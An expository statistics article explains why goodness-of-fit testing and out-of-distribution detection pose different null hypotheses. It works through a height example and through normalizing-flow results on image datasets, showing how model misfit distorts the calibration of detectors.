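# Why goodness-of-fit testing and out-of-distribution detection are not the same problem

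## What does each problem ask?

Goodness-of-fit testing and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection both compare data with a probability distribution. A statistician uses a goodness-of-fit test to evaluate a model, by checking whether the data could have come from the distribution chosen to describe them. The operator of a machine learning system uses OOD detection to evaluate a new input, by checking whether it comes from a different source than the data the system learned from. Andrey Kolmogorov published one of the standard goodness-of-fit tests in 1933. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017. One of the paper's examples is a food classifier to which a user uploads a selfie. The system should reject the picture or pass it to a person instead of labeling it as the most similar dish.

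Goodness-of-fit testing and out-of-distribution detection have different null hypotheses, and the correct answer to one does not determine the correct answer to the other. They share so many methods, though, that *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) treats them as the same problem.

### Two null hypotheses

The data distribution, P, is the unknown distribution that produced the training data. The fitted model, P_θ, is a probability model estimated from those data to approximate P, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Any difference between P_θ and P is called misfit. An out-distribution, Q, is a distribution other than P from which a new input may come.

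A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, H₀, a claim that one keeps unless the data make it implausible. In goodness-of-fit testing the claim concerns the model:

H₀: P = P_θ, against H₁: P ≠ P_θ

The evidence is a set of held-out data, observations from P that played no part in the fitting. In OOD detection the claim concerns a new input x:

H₀: x ~ P, against H₁: x ~ Q for some Q ≠ P

The sign "~" means "comes from". In out-of-distribution detection, the evidence is usually a single input, x. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) explains that this is because, in practice, someone has to decide for each input whether a classifier should process it, whereas most goodness-of-fit tests use a collection of observations.

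The second pair of hypotheses does not involve P_θ. Detectors use P_θ because P is unknown and a fitted model is the obvious substitute. For example, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether a batch of one or more observations came from P_θ or from some other distribution, about which they assume nothing. Statisticians call a test with such an open alternative an omnibus test. If the batch is known to have come from P, a rejection means that the model is wrong, whereas if the model is known to equal P, it means that the batch came from somewhere else. Someone who knows neither cannot tell from the rejection which it is.

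### The vocabulary, on people's heights

A single measurement, height, is enough to show how such tests work. *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu et al., 2025) reports that 2,690 American men aged 20 and over had a mean height of 175.1 cm, with 5 percent below 162.2 cm and 5 percent above 187.2 cm. Let P be the distribution of men's heights, and let P_θ be a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 175.1 cm and a standard deviation of 7.6 cm. The model agrees with the survey to within half a centimeter at all nine published percentiles, so for the moment it can stand in for P. Let Q be the distribution of women's heights, which averaged 161.2 cm in the same survey. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7.0 cm describes them well.

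Suppose a clinic keeps a file of men's heights and receives a new record with the sex left blank. The clinic has to decide whether the record belongs in the file.

The decision depends on a test statistic, or score, which is a number computed from the input. A natural choice is the distance between the recorded height and the men's mean of 175.1 cm. The null distribution is this score's distribution when the null hypothesis is true, which here means among men. Half of all men lie within 5.1 cm of the mean, and 95 percent lie within 14.9 cm. The p-value is the probability, under the null distribution, of a score at least as extreme as the one observed. A record of 161.2 cm, the average woman's height, has a score of 13.9 cm and a p-value of 0.067, because about one man in fifteen is at least that far from the mean. The p-value is not the probability that the record belongs to a man, which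 also depends on how many women's records reach the clinic.

The clinic can use a threshold to turn the p-value into a decision. If it flags every record with a p-value below 0.05, which means every height under 160.2 cm or over 190.0 cm, it flags 5 percent of men (the false alarm rate) and 44 percent of women (the power of the test).

A looser threshold would catch more women but also flag more men. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more suspicious than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For women's records against men's, it is 0.83. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, write the AUROC as one minus the average rank of the OOD inputs among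 in-distribution ones, so the average p-value of a woman's record is 0.17. Many papers also report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that pass when 95 percent of in-distribution inputs pass. The name can mislead because it counts in-distribution inputs as the "positives". In the clinic, FPR95 is 56 percent, which is one minus the power.

Power and AUROC depend on the score and on Q as well as on the model. If the clinic expects women's records in particular, it can score records by shortness instead of distance from the mean. Power at the same false alarm rate then rises to 58 percent and AUROC rises to 0.91, but the clinic no longer flags anyone for being too tall.

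### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

The goodness-of-fit question about the same clinic is whether the bell curve describes men's heights in the first place. No single man can settle that. The usual approach compares two cumulative distribution curves, each of which gives, for every height, the share of people at or below it. The model's curve, F_θ, is smooth. The curve of n held-out observations, F_n, is a staircase that rises by 1/n at each observed height. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

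D = max over x of |F_n(x) − F_θ(x)|

The nine published percentiles allow a rough version of this check. The widest gap among them is 0.009, at 167.5 cm, where the survey's curve is at 0.150 and the model's is at 0.159. With 500 men, a test at the 5 percent level would reject the model only if D exceeded 0.061, because chance alone produces a D above that about 5 percent of the time when heights follow the model exactly.

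Now suppose someone enters the standard deviation as 5 cm by mistake. The model's curve and the true one are then 0.10 apart at their widest, about 6 cm on either side of the mean. The test would almost certainly detect the error with a batch of 500 men, but usually not with a batch of 50, for which the threshold is about 0.19. These thresholds hold only for held-out data. A model fitted to the batch itself lies closer to it than would be expected by chance, so the standard thresholds make the test too lenient.

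The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic works on one number per observation, but an image consists of thousands. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the cumulative distributions of deep generative models have no usable formula, and that tests based on the empirical distribution function lose power exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. One workaround is to reduce each image to a single score, often its log-density under the model, and compare the scores.

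### Densities and latent vectors for images

A normalizing flow is a generative model that supplies such a density exactly. It turns simple noise into data through a chain of reversible steps, so that each image x corresponds to exactly one vector of noise z, its latent vector. Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, gives the log-density as a sum of two terms:

log p_θ(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det J(x)|

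The first term is the log-density of z under the noise distribution, commonly a standard normal. The second is a volume correction, where J is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to x. The density falls where the map from noise to data stretches a region, because the same probability covers more space, and rises where the map squeezes one. The heights model is a one-dimensional flow with z = (x − 175.1)/7.6 and a volume correction of −log 7.6 everywhere. A flow for images stacks many layers, and its correction varies from image to image. One common kind of layer leaves part of the vector unchanged and feeds that part to a small network, which computes a scale and a shift for the rest. This makes both the inverse and the determinant easy to compute. Training adjusts the layers to raise the average log-density of the training images. A tester can then use the density of a new image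 or its latent vector, which should look like a draw from the noise distribution if the image came from P_θ.

Normalizing flows no longer lead in image generation. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues, 2026) places diffusion models, flow matching and few-step generators at the forefront, and notes that these give only limited access to densities. The paper's design restores exact densities. An exact density is useful for studying detection because it removes one source of error from the score.

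Most of the experiments use a few public image sets. CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. Each image in these two sets consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colors). CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. FashionMNIST contains small grayscale pictures of clothing, and researchers often pair it with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In a typical experiment, researchers train a model on one set, treat the distribution it came from as P, and use images from another set as draws from Q.

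### Three senses of "out-of-distribution"

Authors do not all mean the same thing by OOD, and some apparent disagreements about detectors come down to this.

In the broadest sense, an input is OOD when it comes from a distribution other than P. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls test data OOD whenever their joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from that of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, likewise treat "is this point drawn from a different distribution?" as the proper question.

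A narrower sense, which Yang and colleagues describe as the mainstream of the field, counts only new classes of object as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector for image classifiers, treats a photograph with unfamiliar lighting or style as in-distribution because the classifier should still be able to label it. For a detector trained on sharp CIFAR-10 photographs, a blurred photograph of a frog would be OOD in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. The choice between the two depends on which inputs the operator expects the system to handle. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification as a case where a cautious operator may want to reject every departure from the training distribution, even when the class is familiar.

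Some authors also use "OOD" in a third sense, to mean an input that lies where P has low density. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, object that this is outlier detection, a different task. The height example supports their objection, since a man of 200 cm is an outlier, with a p-value of about 0.001, but still comes from P. A woman of 170 cm comes from Q, even though her height is ordinary for a man.

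From here on, OOD has the broad sense unless stated otherwise. The broad sense includes many out-distributions that no operator would care about, but it gives the null hypothesis an exact meaning. Defining OOD as a "new kind of object" does not, because such semantic differences are hard to define rigorously, as Zhang and Wischik note.

### Four cases

The table shows the correct result for each combination of whether the model fits and whether a new input comes from P. It ignores the errors that any test makes by chance.

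| Fitted model | New input | Goodness-of-fit test on held-out data | OOD detector on the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits (P_θ = P) | From P | Keep the model | Accept the input |
| Fits (P_θ = P) | From Q | Keep the model | Flag the input |
| Misfit (P_θ ≠ P) | From P | Reject the model | Accept the input |
| Misfit (P_θ ≠ P) | From Q | Reject the model | Flag the input |

Whether a model is accurate has no bearing on whether a new input comes from the population it is meant to describe, or vice versa. A good model of men's heights remains good when a woman's record arrives. The model with the mistaken standard deviation of 5 cm should be rejected, but a man of 187 cm still belongs to the population of men. His p-value under that model is 0.017, so the clinic would flag him, while under the accurate model it is 0.12 and he would pass.

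Goodness-of-fit testing uses held-out data known to come from P to check whether a model P_θ matches P. Out-of-distribution detection takes P as the standard, even if P is known only imperfectly, and checks whether an input x came from it. The problems also differ in how much data is available. A held-out set can contain thousands of observations, and with enough of them a test can detect even a misfit too small to matter in practice. Someone who must judge a single input cannot make up for a weak test by adding observations.

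The two problems also call for different responses to a rejection. A statistician whose model fails a goodness-of-fit test revises the model, perhaps by fitting a more flexible one. An operator whose detector flags an input sets that input aside. In Yang and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the system warns the driver and hands over control. A flagged input sometimes leads to a new model too. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the right response depends on the kind of shift, so an operator may discard some flagged inputs, remove the noise from others, and retrain on the rest. But this retraining extends the system to a new source of data rather than repairing a poor description of the old one.

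## How did a test of fit come to be used as a detector?

Density-based detection is older than the term "out-of-distribution". Christopher Bishop proposed it in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) because companies could not easily show that a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine use. Inputs unlike the training data were an important potential source of errors, so he suggested fitting a density model to the training data and distrusting the network when a new input had low density under that model. He demonstrated the method on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines carrying several fluids at once.

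### A threshold on density

Zhang and Wischik trace Bishop's rule to a choice between two sources. Suppose that an input comes from Q with probability α and from P otherwise, and write p and q for the two densities. By Bayes' rule, Q is the more probable source when

α q(x) > (1 − α) p(x)

Nobody knows q in advance, so Bishop took it to be a constant, c, on the idea that novel inputs spread widely over a large area. The condition then becomes

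p(x) < c α / (1 − α)

The out-distribution no longer appears, leaving only a threshold on p, the density of P. In practice, detectors use the fitted model's density, p_θ, in place of p.

Suppose one in ten records at the clinic in the height example comes from another source, with heights spread evenly between 100 and 250 cm. Bishop's rule then flags heights below about 153 cm or above about 197 cm. On a bell curve, density falls with distance from the mean, so the rule amounts to the clinic's distance score with a different threshold.

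The rule is the best possible one if Q is uniform. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that scoring inputs by the correct density of P is equivalent to using an ideal classifier that separates P from uniform noise. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, claims more broadly that density estimation on the training set is the best possible detection method in theory, though difficult in practice. But women's heights are not spread evenly over 150 cm, so the clinic could catch more women's records by scoring shortness instead of distance.

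Several other groups adopted density thresholds in the 1990s, one of them to find masses in mammograms. Nalisnick and colleagues reviewed this literature for their 2019 paper on typicality and knew of no method that also flagged inputs whose density was too high.

### House numbers with too high a density

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested Bishop's idea on images. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and then computed the density it assigned to images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

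The training photographs averaged 3.386 bits per dimension, held-out CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464, and the house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference between the held-out photographs and the house numbers adds up to about 3,300 bits. Going by the average log-densities, a house number was therefore about 10^994 times as dense under the model as a held-out photograph. The whole distribution of SVHN log-densities had shifted upward, so a few odd images could not account for the difference.

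A detector that flags low densities would flag the photographs before the house numbers. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) used a newer kind of flow in *The Signal in the Noise* and measured an AUROC of only 0.105 for the density score on this pair, far worse than guessing.

The same reversal appeared when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on FashionMNIST and tested it on MNIST digits (2.958 bits per dimension for held-out clothing, 1.833 for digits), and when they trained it on CelebA faces and tested it on SVHN. They also found it in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and in the variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates images from a set of latent variables. However, Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher density. One explanation is that SVHN images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less.

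The CIFAR-10 model produced good samples, and its 3.46 bits per dimension on held-out photographs was close to the full-sized Glow's 3.35. Its samples never looked like the house numbers in SVHN, even though it assigned higher density to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images.

### The typical set

The probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density, so a region of high density can have a low probability. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there are about 10^28 sequences with 60 heads, so in practice the coin will never land heads 100 times in a row.

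Information theory describes the outcomes that do occur by their average log-probability. The entropy of a distribution with density p is the average negative log-density of its own draws:

H(p) = E_p[−log p(x)]

A batch of M inputs belongs to the typical set of p if its average negative log-density lies within some small distance ε of the entropy:

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H(p) | ≤ ε

By the law of large numbers, the average negative log-likelihood of a batch from p approaches H(p) as the batch grows. Nearly all large batches from p therefore fall in the typical set, however small ε is.

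For a normal distribution, one can work out where the typical set lies. Take d dimensions, a mean μ, and the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The negative log-density of a point is

−log p(x) = (d/2) log(2πσ²) + ‖x − μ‖² / (2σ²)

where ‖x − μ‖ is the distance from the mean. The squared distance averages dσ², so the entropy is

H(p) = (d/2) log(2πσ²) + d/2

Subtracting one from the other leaves

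| −log p(x) − H(p) | = ½ | ‖x − μ‖²/σ² − d |

This difference is zero when x lies σ√d from the mean. With σ = 1 and the 3,072 dimensions of a small color image, √d is about 55.4, and 95 percent of draws lie between 54.0 and 56.8 from the mean. The typical set is thus a thin shell, called the Gaussian annulus. Almost no draws land near the mean, far inside the shell, even though the density is highest there.

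In the typicality paper, Nalisnick and colleagues illustrated this with a normal distribution centered on a plain gray image. The gray image has the highest density, but no sample looks gray. Similarly, an all-black image had the highest density of any input they gave to a model trained on FashionMNIST, yet they never saw the model generate one. They therefore conjectured that SVHN images lie in a dense region outside the typical set of the CIFAR-10 model, and proposed flagging batches whose density is either unusually high or unusually low.

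The argument has two gaps. First, the theorem guarantees that large batches from p fall in the typical set, but the detector relies on the converse, that a batch in the typical set came from p. Another distribution can produce inputs with the same average log-density, and the test will accept them. Second, the guarantee may not hold for small batches. The law of large numbers applies to a single image only if its many dimensions behave somewhat like separate observations. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, knew of suitable concentration results for only two special classes of distribution, neither of which describes natural images in general.

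Wang and colleagues also compared one-sided and two-sided density tests on single images, using a PixelCNN-type model of CIFAR-10. Flagging unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69. It lowered the AUROC against CelebA, whose images mostly had low densities, from 0.88 to 0.77.

### From the model to the data distribution

The typicality test applies the definition of the typical set to a trained model. Its statistic for a batch of M new inputs is

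ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p_θ(x_m) − H(P_θ) |

Nalisnick and colleagues call this a goodness-of-fit test, with the null hypothesis that the batch came from P_θ. To run it, they needed the model's entropy and a threshold for ε̂.

A deep generative model has no formula for its entropy, but one can estimate it by averaging the negative log-densities of many samples from the model. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this, then chose to average over the training images instead because the test detected OOD batches better that way. They set the threshold with a bootstrap, drawing 50 batches of size M with replacement from 5,000 held-out images, computing ε̂ for each batch, and taking the 99th percentile. The test flags any new batch with a larger ε̂.

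Neither step uses samples from P_θ. The training images come from P, so their average negative log-density estimates

E_P[−log p_θ(x)] = H(P) + KL(P ‖ P_θ)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of misfit that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Nalisnick and colleagues present this average as approximating H(P_θ), but the two numbers can be far apart when the model does not fit. They say the held-out set allows for overfitting, the tendency of a model to give its own training images a higher density than fresh ones. The held-out images also come from P, so the threshold sets a false alarm rate of roughly 1 percent for batches from P, whether or not the model fits. The test is therefore calibrated to P, although its stated null hypothesis concerns P_θ.

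The clinic's mistaken model, with a standard deviation of 5 cm instead of 7.6, shows how much this matters. In natural logarithms, the model's entropy is 3.03, while men's heights have an average negative log-density of 3.68 under the model. Consider three ways to test batches of 100 records:

- If the clinic takes both the entropy and the threshold from the model's samples, it tests the stated null hypothesis. More than 99 percent of batches of men fail, as they should in a test of fit, because the model is wrong.
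- If it keeps the model's entropy but sets the threshold on held-out men, only 1 percent of men's batches fail. To let them pass, though, the threshold has to rise to about 1.07. Now suppose a software fault enters 175.1 cm for everyone. This batch has an average of 2.53, only 0.50 from the entropy, so it passes.
- If it takes both numbers from men's records, as Nalisnick and colleagues did with images, 1 percent of men's batches still fail. The threshold is now only about 0.43, and the faulty batch, 1.16 from the men's average, fails too.

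The appendix to the typicality paper compares the two entropy estimates on Glow. The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged.

| Training set | OOD images | Batch size | Entropy from training images | Entropy from model samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 10 | 69% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 2 | 78% | 29% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20% | 16% |
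| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 74% | 73% |

NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. Model samples did better only on MNIST digits in batches of two. They also produced more false alarms on FashionMNIST at a batch size of 25 (6 percent compared with 1 percent), though the estimates varied considerably between runs. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the weaker results mostly to the wider spread of log-densities among samples, and expect better generative models to narrow the gap. If P_θ equaled P, the two estimates would differ only by chance, so the large differences in the table are evidence of misfit.

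However, agreement between the estimates would not prove a good fit. If a bell curve has the same mean and standard deviation as the data, the data's average negative log-density under the curve always equals the curve's entropy, even if the data's true distribution has two peaks. A goodness-of-fit test based on the typicality statistic can therefore miss a serious misfit.

### How well the typicality test detects

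With the training-image estimate, the test corrected the failure that had prompted it. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42 percent of SVHN batches of two and 100 percent of batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1 percent. The next table gives detection rates for more models and image sets. False alarm rates in these experiments ranged from 0 to 5 percent.

| Model | Training set | OOD images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
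|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The three NotMNIST rows use the same two sets of images, but with batches of 25 the detection rate is 100 percent for two of the models and 1 percent for PixelCNN. Under PixelCNN, the log-densities of letters and clothing overlapped almost perfectly, so no test based on log-density alone could separate them. Maximum mean discrepancy, which also used information from the images themselves, flagged every NotMNIST batch of ten or more.

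Larger batches did not always help. When Nalisnick and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-100, a closely related set of photographs with a hundred classes, they flagged only about 20 percent of batches, even with 150 images per batch. This did not surprise them, because they assumed the two sets overlap. The result for Glow trained on CelebA was stranger. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images had a smaller ε̂ than held-out faces, so any threshold that flagged the CIFAR images would also have flagged the faces.

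They also tried a test based directly on the Gaussian annulus, measuring how far an image's latent vector lies from the shell of radius √d. It caught only 35 percent of batches of 25 SVHN images under the CIFAR-10 model, and no MNIST batches under the FashionMNIST model. They suggest that it did poorly because the latent vectors of a trained flow do not necessarily follow a normal distribution, and because the log-density contains a volume correction that the latent vector alone does not supply.

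### The case for treating the problems as one

Some authors go further than borrowing a test and equate the two problems. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* describes out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as "formally known as the goodness-of-fit problem". Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) also equate OOD detection with goodness-of-fit testing in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*.

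There is a good argument for using a goodness-of-fit test as a detector. The test needs only a stated distribution, which need not be a fitted model, and at least one observation. If the distribution is P and the only observation is a new input, the test is an OOD detector. The operator can then set a false alarm rate without collecting examples of Q, and can draw on a century of work on test statistics.

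The small sample is less of an obstacle than it seems, at least for normalizing flows. Bomatter and colleagues point out that if an image comes from P and the flow is perfect, the components of its latent vector are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, so one image provides thousands of observations for an ordinary test of normality.

Because P is unknown, however, each of these papers replaces it with a model at some point. Caron and colleagues first state the null hypothesis that the test data come from the training distribution. They then propose a test whose null hypothesis is that the data come from P_θ. The test is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In an experiment on synthetic data, they take the critical value from held-out parts of the training data, so they calibrate against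 P, much as Nalisnick and colleagues did.

*Testing for Typicality* proves bounds on the typicality test's error rates when the density of P is known, then criticizes existing tests for ignoring that the density is learned. Bomatter and colleagues also start with the ideal case, a perfectly trained flow. For an imperfect flow, they reinterpret the null hypothesis as a limit on how far a latent vector may deviate from normality and independence, and use in-distribution data to set that limit.

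The hypotheses x ~ P_θ and x ~ P are equivalent if and only if P_θ = P. A test of one is then a test of the other, and the model's samples are as good as held-out data for finding the entropy and the threshold. This may not hold if P_θ is only close to P, especially for batches. Suppose the model never produces a kind of input that makes up 1 percent of P. A test of whether inputs came from P_θ can correctly reject every input of that kind, even though they are all in-distribution, and 22 percent of batches of 25 inputs from P contain at least one.

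## What happens to a detector when its model does not fit?

A detector that takes its p-values from the fitted model measures how unusual an input would be among the model's own samples. Let T be the score, with larger values more suspicious. The p-value of an input x is then

p-value = Pr( T(X) ≥ T(x) ), where X ~ P_θ

To get a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent, the operator sets the threshold at the score that 5 percent of the model's samples exceed. But in-distribution inputs come from P, so the actual false alarm rate is the probability under P that T exceeds this threshold. If inputs from P tend to score higher than the model's samples, more than 5 percent of them trigger false alarms. If they tend to score lower, fewer than 5 percent do, but the detector misses OOD inputs that a lower threshold would have caught.

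### A 2 percent error in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose the model is a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. One can also think of it as the noise distribution of a normalizing flow, with x as a latent vector. In the real data, each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of 1.02 instead of 1, and the model is otherwise correct. The score is the squared length of x:

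T = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d², with d = 3,072

Under a standard normal, the density falls as T rises, so flagging large values of T amounts to Bishop's rule of flagging low densities.

For samples from the model, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 3,072 degrees of freedom. Its mean is 3,072 and its standard deviation is √(2 × 3,072), or about 78. The detector's threshold is 3,202, which 5 percent of these samples exceed. For real inputs, T is larger by a factor of 1.02² = 1.0404. Its mean is then 3,196, just below the threshold, and the detector flags 47 percent of real inputs.

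If the true standard deviation is 0.98, real inputs average 2,950, and the detector flags only 0.055 percent of them. Suppose OOD inputs come from a distribution Q with a standard deviation of 1.00, which makes them larger than real inputs. A threshold that flagged 5 percent of real inputs would catch 48 percent of these OOD inputs, but the model's threshold catches only 5 percent. Q is the same distribution as P_θ, so a test of whether inputs came from P_θ accepts 95 percent of the OOD inputs by design.

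The operator can correct both errors without changing the model by computing T for held-out data and setting the threshold at the value that T exceeds for 5 percent of them. The next table compares the two thresholds. In each row, the standard deviation of the OOD inputs is 0.02 larger than that of the real inputs.

| SD of real inputs | SD of OOD inputs | Threshold (source) | False alarm rate | Power | AUROC |
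|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.02 | 3,202 (either) | 5% | 47% | 0.86 |
| 1.02 | 1.04 | 3,202 (model) | 47% | 92% | 0.86 |
| 1.02 | 1.04 | 3,331 (held-out data) | 5% | 46% | 0.86 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 3,202 (model) | 0.055% | 5% | 0.87 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 3,075 (held-out data) | 5% | 48% | 0.87 |

Such a small misfit matters because there are so many dimensions. The average of T shifts by d(σ² − 1), while its standard deviation under the model is only √(2d). Measured in standard deviations, the shift is therefore

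(σ² − 1) √(d/2)

With one dimension, a true standard deviation of 1.02 would raise the false alarm rate from 5 to 5.5 percent. With 100 dimensions the rate would be 9 percent, and for a color image of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 196,608 dimensions, it would be almost 100 percent. This calculation assumes that the standard deviation is off in the same direction for every coordinate. If half of the coordinates had a standard deviation of 1.02 and the other half 0.98, the errors would nearly cancel in T and the false alarm rate would stay at about 5 percent, so a correct false alarm rate does not prove that the model fits.

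The usual measure of a generative model's quality would hardly register this misfit. With σ = 1.02, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and P_θ is

KL(P ‖ P_θ) = (d/2)(σ² − 1 − log σ²) ≈ 1.22 nats

This is about 0.0006 bits per dimension. The two versions of Glow compared earlier, at 3.46 and 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, differ by almost 200 times as much. Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between the nominal and actual false alarm rates to √(KL/2) for any score. For the bound to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point, the divergence for the whole image must be at most 0.0002 nats.

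We cannot tell from the latent vectors alone whether the model fits poorly or the input is OOD. To study how often their detector misses OOD inputs, Bomatter and colleagues assume a perfect flow and an out-distribution whose latent vectors are normal with standard deviation a. With a = 1.02, these latent vectors have the same distribution as those of the real inputs in the example above.

### Why AUROC does not show the problem

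The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so moving the threshold leaves it unchanged. Replacing each score with its p-value under the model also leaves it unchanged, because the p-value always falls as T rises. In the table, the AUROC is 0.86 or 0.87 in every row, while the false alarm rate ranges from 0.055 to 47 percent.

FPR95 does not reveal the error either, because computing it involves setting the threshold so that 95 percent of in-distribution test inputs pass, which corrects the calibration. Between 52 and 54 percent of OOD inputs would then pass for every detector in the table. To find the error, the operator has to set the threshold first and then count how many fresh inputs from P exceed it.

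Bomatter and colleagues checked their own detector this way by plotting the actual false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 test images against the nominal one. The raw scores were miscalibrated because each was the larger of two percentile ranks. If the two ranks were independent, a cutoff at the 95th percentile would flag nearly 10 percent of in-distribution images, because each image has two chances to exceed it. Ranking the combined score against a separate part of the held-out data brought the actual rate close to the nominal one. AUROC could not have shown that this step was needed, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which the step preserves.

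### Comparing latent vectors with the prior or with data

Misfit can also damage the ranking, and then no threshold will help. Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022), in *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied this experimentally with two versions of a latent-space test. One compares a batch with the flow's prior (its noise distribution), and the other compares the batch with the training data.

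Both versions first convert the batch into latent vectors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic needs one number per observation, so Jiang and colleagues project the vectors onto random directions. To show why the directions are random, they use two normal variables with a correlation of 0.8. Along either axis, the values look exactly like draws from a standard normal, but along one diagonal their variance is 0.2 instead of 1. A random direction will almost always reveal some such difference if one exists, although a small batch may not be enough to detect it.

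The one-sample test then computes the statistic in each direction by comparing the batch's projected values with the standard normal curve, and averages the results. The experiments with RealNVP, a normalizing flow, used 50 directions. If the flow is perfect, a large average is evidence that the batch is OOD.

For imperfect flows, Jiang and colleagues propose a two-sample test. It replaces the standard normal curve with the cumulative distribution of the training images' latent vectors, projected onto the same direction. The test then checks whether the batch resembles data from P after both have passed through the same flow, so the flow does not have to turn real images into perfect noise.

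The following AUROC figures are for batches of five images.

| Flow | Training set | OOD images | One-sample test (prior) | Two-sample test (training data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| RealNVP | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| RealNVP | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| RealNVP | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
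| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Glow | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

With RealNVP, changing the reference made little difference on most pairs. It helped when the flow was trained on house numbers and the OOD images were photographs, and hurt when the roles were reversed. With Glow, the one-sample test sometimes ranked in-distribution and OOD batches in almost exactly the wrong order. Larger batches made this worse. When Glow was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, increasing the batch size from five to ten lowered the one-sample test's AUROC from 0.10 to 0.01 and raised the two-sample test's from 0.92 to 0.99.

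Jiang and colleagues explain the reversals by noting that a trained flow is not guaranteed to be perfect, so the latent vectors of OOD images may lie closer to the prior than those of real images. The 3,072-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose real inputs have a standard deviation of 1.02, and each input's score is the absolute difference between its T and a reference value. The one-sample approach uses the model's average T, 3,072, as the reference, and the two-sample approach uses the real inputs' average, 3,196.

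OOD inputs with a standard deviation of 1.00 match the model better than real inputs do. A detector that scores inputs by how far T is from its average under the model therefore has an AUROC of 0.23. Averaging T over batches of five lowers this to 0.01, because the real inputs' deviation from the model is easier to see in a larger batch. If the detector measures distance from the average T of real inputs instead, the AUROC is 0.76 for single inputs and 0.99 for batches of five.

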